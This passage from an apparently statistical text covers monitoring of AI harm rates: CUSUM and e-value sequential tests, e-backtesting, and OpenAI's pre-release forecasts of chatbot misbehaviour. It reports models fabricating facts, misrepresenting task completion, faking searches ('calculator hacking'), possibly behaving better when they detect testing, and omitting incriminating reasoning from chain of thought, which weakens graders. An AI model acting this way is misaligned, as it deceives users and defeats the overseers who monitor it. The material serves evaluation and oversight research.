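The same case study shows how much the results depend on what counts as one incident. The AI Incident Database, which volunteers and editors compile mostly from news stories, had two matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025. The number of people harmed in those entries rose from two to between 10,014 and 110,025. Nearly all of that increase came from two entries that summarised a general problem instead of describing one event. A similar monitor run by the OECD had eight matches for 2024 and 77 for 2025, but removing duplicates and general articles left one case for 2024 and three for 2025. That monitor groups news stories in four-day windows, so a court case that returns to the news months later can appear as a new incident.

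Whether a trend rises or falls can depend on whether incidents are dated by when they happened or when they were reported. Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, analysed 75 incidents with self-driving vehicles between 2014 and 2025. The expected number of incidents rose by 44% every 37 months when they dated each incident by when it happened, but fell over time when they used the date of the report.

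The study borrows methods from disease surveillance, where late and incomplete reports are normal. It first adjusts recent months upwards for incidents that have not yet reached the database. It then fits a regression for counts, which in simplified form is

ln μ(t) = ln E(t) + a + b × t + c × M(t).

Here μ(t) is the expected number of incidents in month t, E(t) is exposure and M(t) is media attention, measured by Google searches. Exposure has no coefficient, so doubling it doubles the expected count. The coefficient b measures drift in the harm rate if E and M capture exposure and media attention well. Abraham and colleagues use a negative binomial distribution when the counts are overdispersed.

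Adjusting for media attention is risky because it can remove part of the drift that the analyst is looking for. Coverage can lead people to report more incidents, but a real increase in harm may also attract coverage.

To date the changes, the study uses an algorithm called PELT. It divides the series into segments with different averages, and chooses the division that minimises

squared distances from the segment averages + penalty × number of changes.

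PELT detects fewer changes as the penalty increases. Unlike the change-point test above, it does not provide a false-alarm rate, so the result can depend heavily on the penalty.

Abraham and colleagues applied the method to 296 deepfake incidents from 2017 to 2025. Nobody knows how many deepfakes people make, so the researchers used the popularity of eight open-source programs on the code-sharing site GitHub to measure exposure. Raw counts surged in 2023, but the series adjusted for exposure shifted upwards in March 2022 and stayed high for 43 months. The shift remained when the researchers changed the penalty, the assumed spread of the counts and how fast old programs lose importance.

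The break is still weak evidence of when the harm rate rose. The regression included a curve for growth over time, and PELT searched what was left after subtracting it. The break is a departure from that fitted trend, so a different curve could move it. A lower penalty gives five segments instead of three. In the last of these, from February to September 2025, the adjusted level is close to its long-run average even though incidents reached a record 13.2 a month, because the exposure measure had grown so much. It is impossible to tell from these data whether deepfakes have become less harmful per use or GitHub stars are a poor measure of use.

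Self-driving cars allow a better check, because companies testing them in California must report their mileage and, within ten days, every collision. Abraham and colleagues compared the monthly number of collisions since 2019 with the number of incidents in the news-based database. The correlation was only 0.12 and remained statistically insignificant when the series were shifted by up to six months. PELT found five changes in the collision record and three in the news record, of which two coincided. When the months were sorted into phases such as "rapid expansion", the two records were in the same phase 15.3% of the time, compared with 9.7% expected by chance.

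The study found that recorded incidents per million miles fell between December 2020 and November 2024, while raw counts were flat. The study therefore suggests that growing use, not worsening safety, explains the number of incidents. But the fall could easily be due to chance (p = 0.27), and the study counted incidents from several states but miles only from California.

Abraham and colleagues conclude that models of news reports can't determine the state of a risk without experts who know how people use the technology. Their clearest example is Cruise, a driverless taxi company that suspended operations in October 2023 after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. Cruise's reported collisions fell from six to eight a month to nearly zero, and PELT detected the change. But the news-based record averaged slightly more incidents in the six months after the suspension than in the six months before,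 because the accident drew so much coverage.

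## Continuous monitoring with sequential tests

A yearly backtest produces a result only at the end of the year, by which time a fault may have harmed people for months. Rerunning the test every Friday on all the data so far could reveal a fault sooner, but it also raises the false-alarm rate, because each rerun is another chance to reject an accurate forecast.

### How weekly retesting inflates false alarms

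Suppose the analyst reruns the exact binomial test each week and rejects whenever the exceedances so far have a tail probability of 5% or less. Two exceedances are enough to reject in the first seven weeks, three up to week 16 and four up to week 26. Each test on its own has a false-alarm rate of at most 5%, but a chatbot whose mean is still 2 has a 12% chance of failing at least one of the year's 52 tests, compared with 1.9% for a single test in week 52.

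The problem gets worse the longer the analyst keeps testing. Ramdas and Wang (2025), in *Hypothesis Testing with E-values*, explain that under typical conditions the p-value will eventually fall below 5% even if the null hypothesis is true. An analyst who waits for this before stopping is certain to reject the null, which statisticians call "sampling to a foregone conclusion". Two kinds of monitor avoid this by accounting for repeated looks from the start.

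### The CUSUM chart

The British statistician E. S. Page proposed the CUSUM (cumulative sum) chart in 1954 for inspecting factory output. It keeps a running score:

S(t) = max(0, S(t−1) + N(t) − k), starting from S(0) = 0.

N(t) is the week's incident count, and k is a reference value between the acceptable mean μ0 and the mean to detect, μ1. The chart gives an alarm when S reaches a level h. For Poisson counts, the best k is (μ1 − μ0) / ln(μ1/μ0). For a rise from 2 to 3, this is 2.47, which the analyst can round to 2.5.

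The score falls by 0.5 a week on average if the mean is 2, so it stays near zero, and rises by 0.5 a week on average if the mean is 3. With h = 7, weekly counts of 4, 3, 1, 5, 4 and 6 give scores of 1.5, 2, 0.5, 3, 4.5 and 8, so the alarm goes off in the sixth week.

While the mean stays at 2, the chart's average time to a false alarm is about 165 weeks, or just over three years. If the mean rises to 3 when the score is at zero, the chart takes an average of about 12 weeks to detect the change. Detecting a rise to 4 takes five or six weeks. Raising h from 7 to 8 would make the average time to a false alarm about 1.6 times as long, but would add two weeks to the average delay in detecting a rise to 3.

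Because the score can't go below zero, a long safe period doesn't dilute a later rise as it does in a yearly total. But the guarantee covers only the average time between false alarms. Even if the harm rate never changed, about a quarter of years would contain a false alarm, and a chart that ran forever would eventually give one. That may be acceptable if an alarm only makes engineers read the incident files, but less so if it takes the chatbot out of service.

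### E-values and Ville's inequality

An e-value is a measure of evidence whose expected value is at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true. It is like the money a gambler has after starting with one dollar and betting against the null hypothesis at fair odds.

For the chatbot, the gambler bets that the mean is 3 rather than 2. Each week's payoff is a likelihood ratio, the probability of the week's result if the mean is 3 divided by its probability if the mean is 2. An exceedance multiplies the gambler's money by 18.5/5.27, or 3.51, and a quiet week multiplies it by 81.5/94.7, or 0.861. If the mean is really 2, the expected factor is

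5.27% × 3.51 + 94.73% × 0.861 = 1,

so the gambler has no advantage. Write M(t) for the product of the factors up to week t. The analyst gives an alarm when M reaches 20, which three exceedances in the first eight weeks would be enough to do.

By Ville's inequality, which dates from 1939, the chance that M *ever* reaches 20 is at most 5% if the null hypothesis is true. The proof is short. Whatever has happened so far, next week's factor has an expected value of at most 1, so the expected value of M(T) is at most 1 for any week T. This remains true if the analyst freezes M when it first reaches 20, since freezing it just means multiplying by 1 from then on. The frozen product is never negative, and it is at least 20 whenever an alarm has occurred. Therefore

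20 × P(alarm by week T) ≤ E[frozen product] ≤ 1,

and the probability of an alarm by week T is at most 1/20. Because T can be as large as we like, the 5% covers the chatbot's whole life.

The analyst can also stop early for any reason and report the current value of M as evidence. An outside auditor could take over and multiply M by factors from new weeks, and Ramdas and Wang prove that the guarantee would still hold.

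### What indicators cost in weeks

When the mean is 3, the logarithm of M grows on average by

0.185 × ln 3.51 + 0.815 × ln 0.861 = 0.109 a week.

The logarithm of 20 is 3.00, so M takes about 27 weeks to get there. (The true average is a few weeks longer, because M can cross 20 only in a week with an exceedance and usually overshoots.)

The analyst can bet on the counts instead. A week with N incidents then multiplies M by e^(−1) × 1.5^N. This factor is 0.37 for no incidents, 1.24 for three and 21 for ten, so a single week with ten incidents could set off the alarm by itself. At a mean of 3, the logarithm of M grows by an average of 3 × ln 1.5 − 1, or 0.216, a week, and M takes about 14 weeks to reach 20. Reducing the counts to indicators delays the alarm by 13 weeks, during which the chatbot causes about 13 more incidents than it would have at a mean of 2.

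If traffic varies, the factor becomes (λ1/λ0)^N × e^(−(λ1 − λ0)E), where λ0 and λ1 are the two harm rates and E is the week's exposure. The factor's expected value is below 1 if the true rate is lower than λ0, so the same product can test whether the chatbot's harm rate is within a safety limit of λ0.

Checking the data every week doesn't necessarily require collecting more of it. Ramdas and Wang compare two tests of whether a coin is fair or lands heads 60% of the time, each with error rates of about 5%. The best test with a fixed sample needs 280 tosses. A sequential test, which stops when the likelihood ratio reaches 20 or falls to 0.05, needs an average of about 139 when the coin is biased and 138 when it is fair.

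But if the mean rises only to 2.4, a gambler who bets on 3 will usually lose money over time, and M may never reach 20. The CUSUM score with k = 2.5 also tends to fall in this case. Betting on 2.4 would detect a rise to 2.4 in about 80 weeks and a rise to 3 in about 20 weeks. An analyst who doesn't know how large a rise to expect can split the dollar between bets on different means, or adjust the bet as results come in.

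### Good years delay the alarm

All these times assume that the mean rises in week 1. If the mean first stays at 2 for 52 weeks, M shrinks, typically to 0.019 for the exceedance version and 0.00005 for the count version. M has to recover from that loss after the mean rises, so detection takes longer.

| Monitor | Weeks to alarm if the mean rises to 3 at once | If it rises after a year at 2 |
|---|---|---|
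| E-value from exceedances | 27 | 64 |
| E-value from counts | 14 | 59 |
| CUSUM from counts | 12 | 12 or fewer |

The counts lose most of their advantage because they also gave stronger evidence that the first year was safe. A single e-value is therefore a poor alarm for a product that has been safe for years.

Restarting the bet solves this, but the drawback depends on the method. One option is to start again with a new dollar at planned dates, such as the launch of each model version. Each restart has its own 5% chance of a false alarm, so four restarts allow up to a 19% chance of at least one.

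Another option is to divide the original dollar into four and start betting another 25 cents every 13 weeks, which keeps the total false-alarm probability at 5%. If the mean rises at mid-year, the 25 cents that enter play then must grow 80-fold to reach 20 dollars. With these counts, that takes about 20 weeks, compared with 37 for an undivided dollar in play since January.

The third option is to reset M to 1 whenever it falls below 1. This turns the e-value into a CUSUM, because the logarithm of M then rises and falls like S and never goes below zero. The chart's alarm level of 7 corresponds to a product of about 17. However, resetting M removes the lifetime guarantee and leaves only a long average time between false alarms.

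Both kinds of monitor also depend on the Poisson model. If incidents arrive in batches of four and the weekly mean is still 2, the expected factor from the counts is 2.8 instead of 1, so Ville's inequality no longer applies. The expected factor from exceedances is closer to 1, at 1.10, but that monitor is still invalid. Betting on the number of separate faults would restore the guarantee. Separately, if reviewers need four weeks to finish confirming a week's incidents, every alarm comes four weeks later.

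### E-backtesting at banks

Wang, Wang and Ziegel (2026) brought this approach to bank risk forecasts under the name *e-backtesting*. Their main target is expected shortfall, the average loss in the worst share p of cases. Let L be the day's loss, z the announced value-at-risk and r the announced expected shortfall. The day's e-value is

e = max(L − z, 0) / (p × (r − z)).

The ratio e is the actual loss beyond the threshold divided by its expected value according to the forecasts. Each day the tester chooses a share λ from past data only and stakes that share of the money, which multiplies the total by 1 − λ + λe. The null hypothesis is that the bank never understates its expected shortfall and always gets its value-at-risk right. To test only the frequency of exceedances, the tester can replace e with I/p, where I is the exceedance indicator. The chatbot's factors of 3.51 and 0.861 come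 from this second bet, with λ = 13.9%.

In *On E-Backtesting*, Oestmann and Dickhaus (2026) simulated banks that announced a fixed fraction of their true 1% value-at-risk and expected shortfall, and recorded how many days of data the sequential test needed to detect the understatement 80% of the time.

| Losses | Announced share of true risk | Days needed, alarm at 3.5 | Days needed, alarm at 20 |
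|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 50% | 46 | 84 |
| Normal | 80% | 384 | 653 |
| Normal | 90% | 1,708 | 2,861 |
| More extreme (t-distribution) | 80% | 1,371 | 2,343 |
| More extreme (t-distribution) | 90% | over 6,000 | over 6,000 |

Six thousand trading days is about 24 years. The lower alarm level of 3.5 comes from a proposal by the statistician Glenn Shafer for tests with roughly 5% false alarms. With accurate forecasts of normal losses, the product passed 3.5 in 3.7% of 1,000-day simulations and passed 20 in 0.16%. Oestmann and Dickhaus therefore recommend the lower level. But Ville's inequality guarantees only that the false alarm rate at 3.5 is at most 29%, so the 5% figure depends on the kinds of loss and the length of record they simulated.

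Detection takes much longer when exceedances are rarer. For a bank that reports the correct value-at-risk but only half the true average excess over it, the calculated minimum is about 339 days when exceedances have a 5% probability, 1,811 at 1% and 18,124 at 0.1%. These figures assume the lower alarm level, 80% power and the type of loss that is easiest to test. However, the test can need fewer days because it may stop early.

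The standard betting rules use the entire record, so they adjust slowly when a forecast is right on average but wrong in volatile periods. Tests that set bets using only the last 50 days detected such faults substantially more often.

The requirement of a correct value-at-risk is a problem if the bank publishes only its expected shortfall. Wang and Yu (2026), in *E-Backtesting Expected Shortfall without Value-at-Risk Forecasts under Time-series Models*, show that substituting an estimate doesn't work, because any error in it pushes the expected factor above 1 even when the bank's expected shortfall is correct. They instead compute the product for every plausible value-at-risk and keep the smallest, so the test raises an alarm only if every plausible value would trigger one. The null hypothesis is then only that the bank never understates its expected shortfall, although the version for changing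 volatility assumes a standard model of how the value-at-risk moves.

They also warn that a tester who only counts losses above the announced expected shortfall would miss losses that become larger without becoming more frequent.

### Monitors for deployed models

Podkopaev and Ramdas (2022) applied sequential testing to deployed machine-learning models. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes the method as testing the null hypothesis that a model's average error since launch never exceeds its error before launch by more than a set tolerance. The tester computes an upper confidence bound on the earlier error and a lower bound on the average since launch, and raises an alarm when the lower bound exceeds the upper bound by more than the tolerance. The lower bound must hold at all times simultaneously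 so that repeated checks don't inflate the risk of a false alarm. Every case in the calculation needs a true label, meaning that someone has established whether the model was right.

An average since launch is slow to reflect a recent decline. Timans, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift*, test a stricter null hypothesis, that the expected loss is within the limit at *every* step, given the past. A chatbot that goes over its weekly limit only during exam season violates this hypothesis, even if its average since launch has always been acceptable. With a loss z(t) between 0 and 1 and a limit ε, the product is

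M(t) = M(t−1) × (1 + λ(t) × (z(t) − ε)),

and the bet λ(t) depends only on earlier losses. The method makes no assumption about how or why the data change, but it needs a true label after each decision.

In one experiment, an image classifier had to flag pictures unlike its training data, and the share of such pictures rose in steps over 1,500 observations. The limit on the error rate and the permitted chance of a false alarm were both 10%. Over 50 runs, comparing the average error with the limit gave too many false alarms. The e-value monitors stayed within the permitted false-alarm rate but gave alarms later, and the product above was the quickest of them. It was also the quickest monitor with a false-alarm guarantee on satellite images from later years than the training data, and on readings from a ship's turbine that was wearing out.

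Timans and colleagues likewise find that later changes take longer to detect, because the product first has to offset the evidence from the safe period. They shorten the delay by basing bets on only recent observations, such as the last 50, though this makes the monitor more sensitive to misleading data.

They also describe a reversed bet, which replaces z − ε with ε − z. Its product grows when losses are below the limit, so a developer could use it to prove compliance. That proof covers future use only if the data keep coming from the same distribution, but a deployed chatbot's users and questions change.

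*Conformal martingales* test another null hypothesis, that the order of the observations carries no information. They bet on how unusual each new observation is compared with earlier ones. Weighted versions adjust for input changes that the developer expects, so an alarm indicates some other change. The test needs no labels if it measures unusualness from the inputs alone. But Zhang and colleagues object that a change in the data isn't necessarily harmful. For example, a chatbot might receive far more tax questions in April and answer them all well.

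Zhang and colleagues themselves keep Podkopaev and Ramdas's null hypothesis and try to save labels. At each step, their monitor receives one case with a true label and 15 without. A second AI model labels all 16. In its simplest form, the estimate of the error is

average error on the 15 cases, by the AI's labels + (true error − error by the AI's label) on the labelled case.

The second term corrects the AI's bias on average, so the guarantee on false alarms holds even if the AI's labels are inaccurate. Better labels make the estimate less variable and help the test raise an alarm sooner.

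One test of the new monitor used a small language model that answered multiple-choice and other benchmark questions, which became harder from step 200. The average error passed the limit at step 280. The new monitor, which uses both true labels and labels from a model, raised an alarm at about step 500, and the monitor that used only true labels did so at about step 530. The alarm came earlier with a stronger labelling model, at step 509 on average with the weakest of five and step 450 with the strongest, GPT-4.1. In another test, on images with gradually increasing noise, the error passed the limit at step 600. The alarms came at about step 760 with both kinds of label and 800 with true labels only, while a monitor with no true labels raised no alarm in the period tested.

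The reduction in delay is small compared with the delay that remains. Even with the AI's help, the language-model monitor needed about 220 steps to raise an alarm after the limit was passed. For most experiments, the researchers also allowed a total false-alarm probability of 25%, and a lower probability would have delayed the alarms further.

These monitors suit misbehaviour that is common enough to appear in a random sample. If 1% of a chatbot's replies contain some minor fault and the share doubles, an e-value that bets on 2% reaches 20 after about 770 reviewed replies. For the chatbot's incidents, which rise from two to three per million conversations, reaching 20 would take about 14 million reviewed conversations. No team of human reviewers could read that many, so a monitor for serious incidents has to rely on complaints and automated screening.

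## Forecasts of harmful behaviour in deployed language models, checked against production

The chatbot and its forecaster are invented, but OpenAI has published real forecasts of this kind. *Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment* (June 2026) reports predicted rates of misbehaviour for a new model alongside the rates OpenAI later measured in ChatGPT. It is the closest thing yet to a backtest of a language model's harm rate. It gives one forecast per type of misbehaviour for a single two-week window, so an analyst can test the average rates but not the timing of incidents.

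### Replaying old conversations with a new model

The researchers start with users' conversations with the model currently in service. They pick a user's message at random, delete everything after it, and have the unreleased model write the next reply. An AI grader checks each reply for misbehaviour, and the share of bad replies is the forecast. After the release, the same grader checks the new model's replies to real users.

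A model might behave better if it recognises that it is being tested, and replaying conversations makes the test harder to recognise. When GPT-5.2 classified conversations as real use or a test, it labelled 5.4% of real ChatGPT conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones as tests. For conventional evaluations, the figure was at least 98.9%.

The method simulates only one reply, so it doesn't capture how the user would have reacted to it. It also covers only part of ChatGPT's traffic, because the researchers excluded business customers, outside developers, coding agents, temporary chats, conversations with attachments, and users who don't allow OpenAI to use their data for improving models. The production rates cover the same part, so the comparison is fair, but it doesn't measure harm in the excluded traffic.

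### The blinded forecasts for GPT-5.4

The main test covered 20 categories. Eleven are kinds of content that OpenAI prohibits or treats as unsafe, such as hate, help with violent crime, and encouragement of emotional dependence. The other nine mostly concern honesty, such as inventing facts or claiming to have finished a task. The forecasts for GPT-5.4 came from about 200,000 conversations with its predecessor, GPT-5.2.

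The team registered its first forecasts in early March 2026, before the release, and measured outcomes in about 700,000 conversations from 7 to 21 days after it. The team then made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April, one day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. These forecasts were blinded, but the period they described was already over, so a regulator would have to trust the company's claim that nobody had seen the outcomes.

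The scoring rule, which the team also registered, is the negative log-likelihood per reply. For a forecast p and an observed rate r,

score = −[r ln p + (1 − r) ln(1 − p)].

The score is lowest when p equals r. Kupiec's ratio is 2n times the gap between the forecast's score and this minimum, where n is the number of replies.

The researchers compared the simulation with two simpler forecasts. The first kept each rate the same as under GPT-5.2. The second, available for nine categories, started from the results of OpenAI's existing evaluation on deliberately difficult prompts. It converted them into production rates using a line fitted to three earlier models.

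The evaluation used a sign-flip test to judge whether the average difference in score could be due to chance. If the two methods are equally good, each category's difference was just as likely to have the opposite sign. The test goes through every combination of signs, over a million for 20 categories, and counts how many favour the simulation at least as strongly as the real data.

| Version of the analysis | Categories where simulation beat the previous rates | Categories where it beat the difficult prompts |
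|---|---|---|
| Forecasts before release | 11 of 20 (p = 0.64) | 7 of 9 (p = 0.13) |
| Blinded forecasts of 20 April | 12 of 20 (p = 0.20) | 8 of 9 (p = 0.006) |
| After corrections | 11 of 20 (p = 0.66) | 6 of 9 (p = 0.047) |

The team corrected two errors after seeing the outcomes. Someone had copied GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 turns instead of 267.7, and the code for the difficult-prompts forecast contained a mistake. Both errors had made the simulation look better. The researchers say the corrected result against the difficult-prompts forecast should not count as confirmatory, even though p is below 0.05.

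### How accurate the forecasts were

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a summary of the study, reports that forecasts were off by a median factor of 1.5. For a true rate of 10 per 100,000, an error of that size would give a forecast of either 15 or 6.7 per 100,000. The worst errors were roughly ten times larger.

The study also reports a correlation of 0.91 between the logarithms of forecast and observed rates, over 60 forecasts for three models. A high correlation is to be expected, because some categories are a hundred times as common as others and stay that way from one model to the next. For GPT-5.4 alone, the correlation calculated from the published rates is 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for a forecast that reuses GPT-5.2's rates.

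Overall, the simulation's forecasts were no more accurate than assuming that rates would stay the same as the previous model's. The researchers point out that the simulation did better in 8 of the 11 categories whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. But the assumption of no change is, by definition, wrong by at least that much in those categories, and nobody knows before the release which categories they will be.

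The evidence on direction is stronger. Among 13 changes of at least 1.5 times in prohibited content, across three releases, the simulation correctly predicted a rise or fall in 12 and the difficult prompts in 7. (Three of the prompts' six misses were ties, because no model had produced any extremist content on them.)

The most worrying thing about the errors for a safety team is their direction, since the forecast was too low in all nine of the GPT-5.4 categories with the largest errors. The worst was "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had run a search. The forecast was 1.7 per 100,000 turns and the observed rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Using GPT-5.2's rate of 11.0 as the forecast would have been too low by a factor of about three.

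To find the cause, the researchers replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. Since the model and the conversations are the same, any gap between that simulation and production must come from the simulated environment or from chance. Most of the largest errors came from one of these two sources. With a perfect environment, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect that they had generated replies with different software from what serves users, and say they have since fixed this.

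Agents that use tools are harder to simulate, because their behaviour depends on files and websites that change. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could also cause the harm being forecast. For coding agents inside OpenAI, the researchers therefore used a second model to simulate the tools' responses. A third model, shown a real and a simulated run, at first mistook the simulated run for the real one 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, close to chance, once the second model had access to the original run, a copy of the code, past tool responses and read-only network services.

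### A coverage test on the published rates

OpenAI did not apply a coverage test to its forecasts. The ratios below are new calculations from its rounded rates, assuming 700,000 graded turns in production and 200,000 in the simulation. The cut-off for both ratios is 3.84.

| Category | Forecast per 100,000 | Observed per 100,000 | Kupiec's ratio, forecast taken as exact | Ratio allowing for error in the forecast |
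|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violent wrongdoing | 15.9 | 15.9 | 0 | 0 |
| Self-harm | 5.5 | 3.7 | 4.7 | 0.9 |
| Misrepresenting work completion | 281.2 | 259.1 | 12.5 | 2.8 |
| Sexual content | 92.1 | 110.2 | 23 | 5.1 |
| Extremism | 1.3 | 4.6 | 35 | 6.9 |
| Calculator hacking | 1.7 | 35.2 | 1,024 | 101 |

For extremism, the forecast implied about 9 incidents in 700,000 turns, and the grader found about 32. Kupiec's likelihood-ratio statistic for these counts is 35, which would normally be overwhelming evidence against the forecast. For violent wrongdoing, the forecast matches the observed rate to the published precision.

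The exact sample size is uncertain. *Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment* lists about 700,000 conversations for the window, and the grader labelled one reply in each. But the published rates come from a "validation split" whose exact size the paper doesn't give. Because the ratio is proportional to the number of turns, the extremism forecast would still fail with any split larger than about 76,000 turns.

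### A forecast based on two events

Kupiec's test treats the announced rate as a known number. That was reasonable for the chatbot, whose forecaster was committed to that rate. OpenAI's forecasts, however, are estimates from a sample, and for rare categories the sample contains very few incidents.

Each forecast is (K + ½)/(N + 1), where K is the number of bad replies among N simulated ones. The added half keeps the forecast above zero when K is zero. With N at about 200,000, a forecast of 1.3 per 100,000 means K was about two. Two bad replies are compatible with any true rate from about 0.1 to 3.6 per 100,000.

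A fairer test compares the two counts. Simulation and production together had about 34 extremist replies. The simulation supplied 200,000 of the 900,000 turns, so if the rates were equal, each of these replies would have a 2/9 chance of coming from it. That predicts seven or eight extremist replies in the simulation, which had two. The ratio falls from 35 to 6.9, and the exact p-value rises from about three in a billion to about 2%. Among 20 independent categories with accurate forecasts, at least one would have a p-value that low about a third of the time. The extremism forecast was probably too low, but the evidence for this is much weaker than Kupiec's ratio suggests.

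If the forecasts are treated as exact, 15 of the 20 fail at the 5% level. After the same adjustment for the simulation's sampling error, nine fail, and calculator hacking fails in both cases.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) compares simulations of GPT-5.6 Sol and an older model, so some faults in the simulated environment cancel out. It applies Fisher's exact test, which treats both counts as uncertain, at a 10% significance level. Only two changes are significant: a rise of about 40% in prohibited sexual content and a fall of about 40% in unsafe mental-health replies. OpenAI did not correct for testing several categories.

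### Small errors in large samples

More data solves the problem of uncertain forecasts, but it also makes Kupiec's test reject forecasts for small errors. The forecast rate for misrepresenting work completion was 281.2 and the observed rate was 259.1, an error of about 8%. Few safety decisions would depend on that difference, but the test easily rejects the forecast because, with nearly 2,000 expected incidents, any error above about 4.5% is statistically significant. No simulation of ChatGPT will be that accurate, so the test will reject every forecast if there are enough turns.

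The analyst should therefore set a tolerance in advance and test whether the true rate lies within it. With a tolerance of a factor of 1.5 in either direction, the forecasts for misrepresented work and sexual content would pass comfortably, and the forecast for calculator hacking would still fail. A developer might choose a narrower tolerance for the most serious categories, but would then need many more simulated turns to show that a forecast met it.

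The registered scoring rule has a related weakness. It averages score differences across categories, and these differences are much larger for common misbehaviour than for rare misbehaviour. The difference against the simulation on fabricated facts was about 70 times as large as the difference in its favour on extremism. A method could therefore win under this rule while forecasting every rare and serious harm badly.

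### When the grader is wrong

All of these rates are really rates of *flagged* replies. If the grader catches a share s of the bad replies and wrongly flags a share f of the good ones, then

flagged rate ≈ s × true rate + f.

Suppose the grader catches 80% of extremist replies and wrongly flags two harmless replies in 100,000. A true rate of 1 per 100,000 then produces a flagged rate of 2.8, and a true rate of 2 produces 3.6, so the flagged rate rises by only 29% when the true rate doubles. For rare behaviour, even a tiny rate of false flags can account for most of the flagged replies. OpenAI acknowledges that its labels may be imprecise for low-prevalence behaviour.

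Using the same grader before and after release removes some of this problem, because a constant error affects both the forecast and the outcome. But the forecast can then match the observed rate exactly while both are wrong. To detect this, people would have to check a random sample of the flagged replies, and a much larger sample of the unflagged ones to estimate how many harmful replies the grader missed.

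The grader's error may also change from model to model. Graders detect several kinds of dishonesty by reading the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before replying. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about 53% fewer flags for more severe misbehaviour than GPT-5.6 Sol had. It also reports that Astra is less likely to include incriminating information in its chain of thought. Astra also did better on tests that don't depend on its reasoning, so it probably did improve. But part of the drop in flags could come from misbehaviour that the grader no longer detects, and the flags alone aren't enough to tell how much.

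### Rates that change from week to week

The study also includes weekly rates for earlier models, which vary a good deal. In the median category, the rate varied more within one model's deployment than from one model to the next. In the categories with the largest variation, most of the difference was between models.

Some of the weekly variation is chance. The sample for GPT-5 had about 200,000 conversations over 14 weeks, or roughly 14,000 a week. In a category with 10 incidents per 100,000 turns, that gives one or two incidents a week, a count that can easily double or drop to zero even when the underlying rate hasn't changed. The researchers left out weeks with unusually small samples, but this doesn't remove the noise from the other weeks.

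The researchers also warn that OpenAI updated system prompts and made other adjustments during these deployments. If a rate fell in a week when OpenAI edited the prompt, the cause could be the edit or a change in what users asked. Taken at face value, the variation suggests that forecasts should start from the most recent conversations. The GPT-5.4 forecasts instead drew on a long period to cover more kinds of use.

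To run a conditional backtest on such a series, an analyst would need:

- a forecast for each week, fixed before the week began, with a threshold and its coverage rate;
- the number of graded turns and flagged replies in each week;
- a dated log of system-prompt edits, model updates and changes to safeguards;
- a grader and sampling method that stayed the same throughout.

OpenAI has published the weekly rates only as charts, without weekly forecasts or any test of independence. The charts omit GPT-5.4 because its data cover too short a period. There appears to be no published conditional backtest of a deployed language model's incident rate.

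The last requirement may be the hardest to meet. OpenAI also published forecasts for GPT-5.5, but it later changed the simulation so much that it could not fairly compare those forecasts with production. A developer that keeps improving its methods will have to run the old version alongside the new one to build up a record long enough to test.

The charts also cover too little time, at most about 25 weeks across three models. At a 5% coverage rate, that gives little more than one expected exceedance per category. Pooling the 20 categories would raise the expected total to about 25 exceedances, but a single prompt edit could change several categories at once.

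Daily forecasts would be more practical for common misbehaviour. The GPT-5.4 sample averaged 50,000 turns a day, which would contain about 160 fabricated facts at the observed rate. A year of daily forecasts would produce about 18 exceedances on average, enough to give the clustering tests some power. The forecaster would also have to allow for overdispersion in the daily counts.

### Forecasts from public conversations

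Outside auditors can't replay ChatGPT's private conversations. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) tested whether conversations from the public WildChat collection could be used instead. The WildChat conversations date from 2023 and 2024, and about two-thirds of those sampled contain at most two user messages.

In the main study's comparison, forecasts for three models were wrong by an average factor of 2.44 when based on WildChat and 1.75 when based on recent private data. Individual errors could be much larger. Sheahan and Carroll, who included more models, found that 95% of the forecasts fell within a factor of about 11 of the production rate. An auditor could use such a forecast to tell common failures from rare ones, but not to check whether a model is 20% over a safety limit.

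The forecasts were worst for the six categories most closely connected with agents and tools, such as lying about tool results. Errors there were about 37 times as large as in the other categories, probably because WildChat contains almost no conversations of that kind. Auditors usually can't read a model's chain of thought, and hiding it from the grader increased the average error for misalignment categories from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0. Most of the increase came from judging whether a model had concealed its uncertainty.

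### Extrapolating to behaviour too rare to observe

OpenAI says its simulation can't be expected to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. The chatbot's incidents are well below that rate, at two per million conversations. A simulation of 200,000 conversations would have a 67% chance of containing no incidents, and if it contained none, rates up to 15 per million would still be plausible by the rule of three.

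Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, try to get around this by getting more information from each query. A model can answer the same query differently each time, so each query has an *elicitation probability*, the chance that a reply shows the harmful behaviour. A query with a probability of one in 10,000 will look safe in almost any ordinary test, but the tester can measure that probability by sampling many replies or by calculating how likely the model is to produce a particular harmful text.

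The method then uses the few riskiest queries to predict how risky the worst query in a much larger set will be. It converts each elicitation probability p into a score,

ψ = −ln(−ln p),

which rises as p rises. Extreme-value theory, the mathematics of maxima, suggests that for many distributions the logarithm of the share of queries scoring above ψ is close to a straight line at high scores:

ln(share above ψ) = aψ + b.

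The tester fits a and b to the ten highest scores. About one query in n should score higher than the worst of n queries, so the tester forecasts that worst score by setting the share to 1/n and solving for ψ.

In practice, each tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies −ln p by the same factor, where p is the worst query's probability of eliciting the behaviour. Suppose p is one in a million for the worst query in 100 and one in 10,000 for the worst in 1,000. Then −ln p falls by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2. Another fall of a third takes it to 6.1, so the worst query in 10,000 should elicit the behaviour about 0.2% of the time. For the worst in 100,000, the forecast is about 1.7%.

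A deployment can be dangerous even if no single query is. If query i has elicitation probability p(i), and users send each query once, the chance of at least one harmful reply is

1 − (1 − p(1)) × (1 − p(2)) × … × (1 − p(n)).

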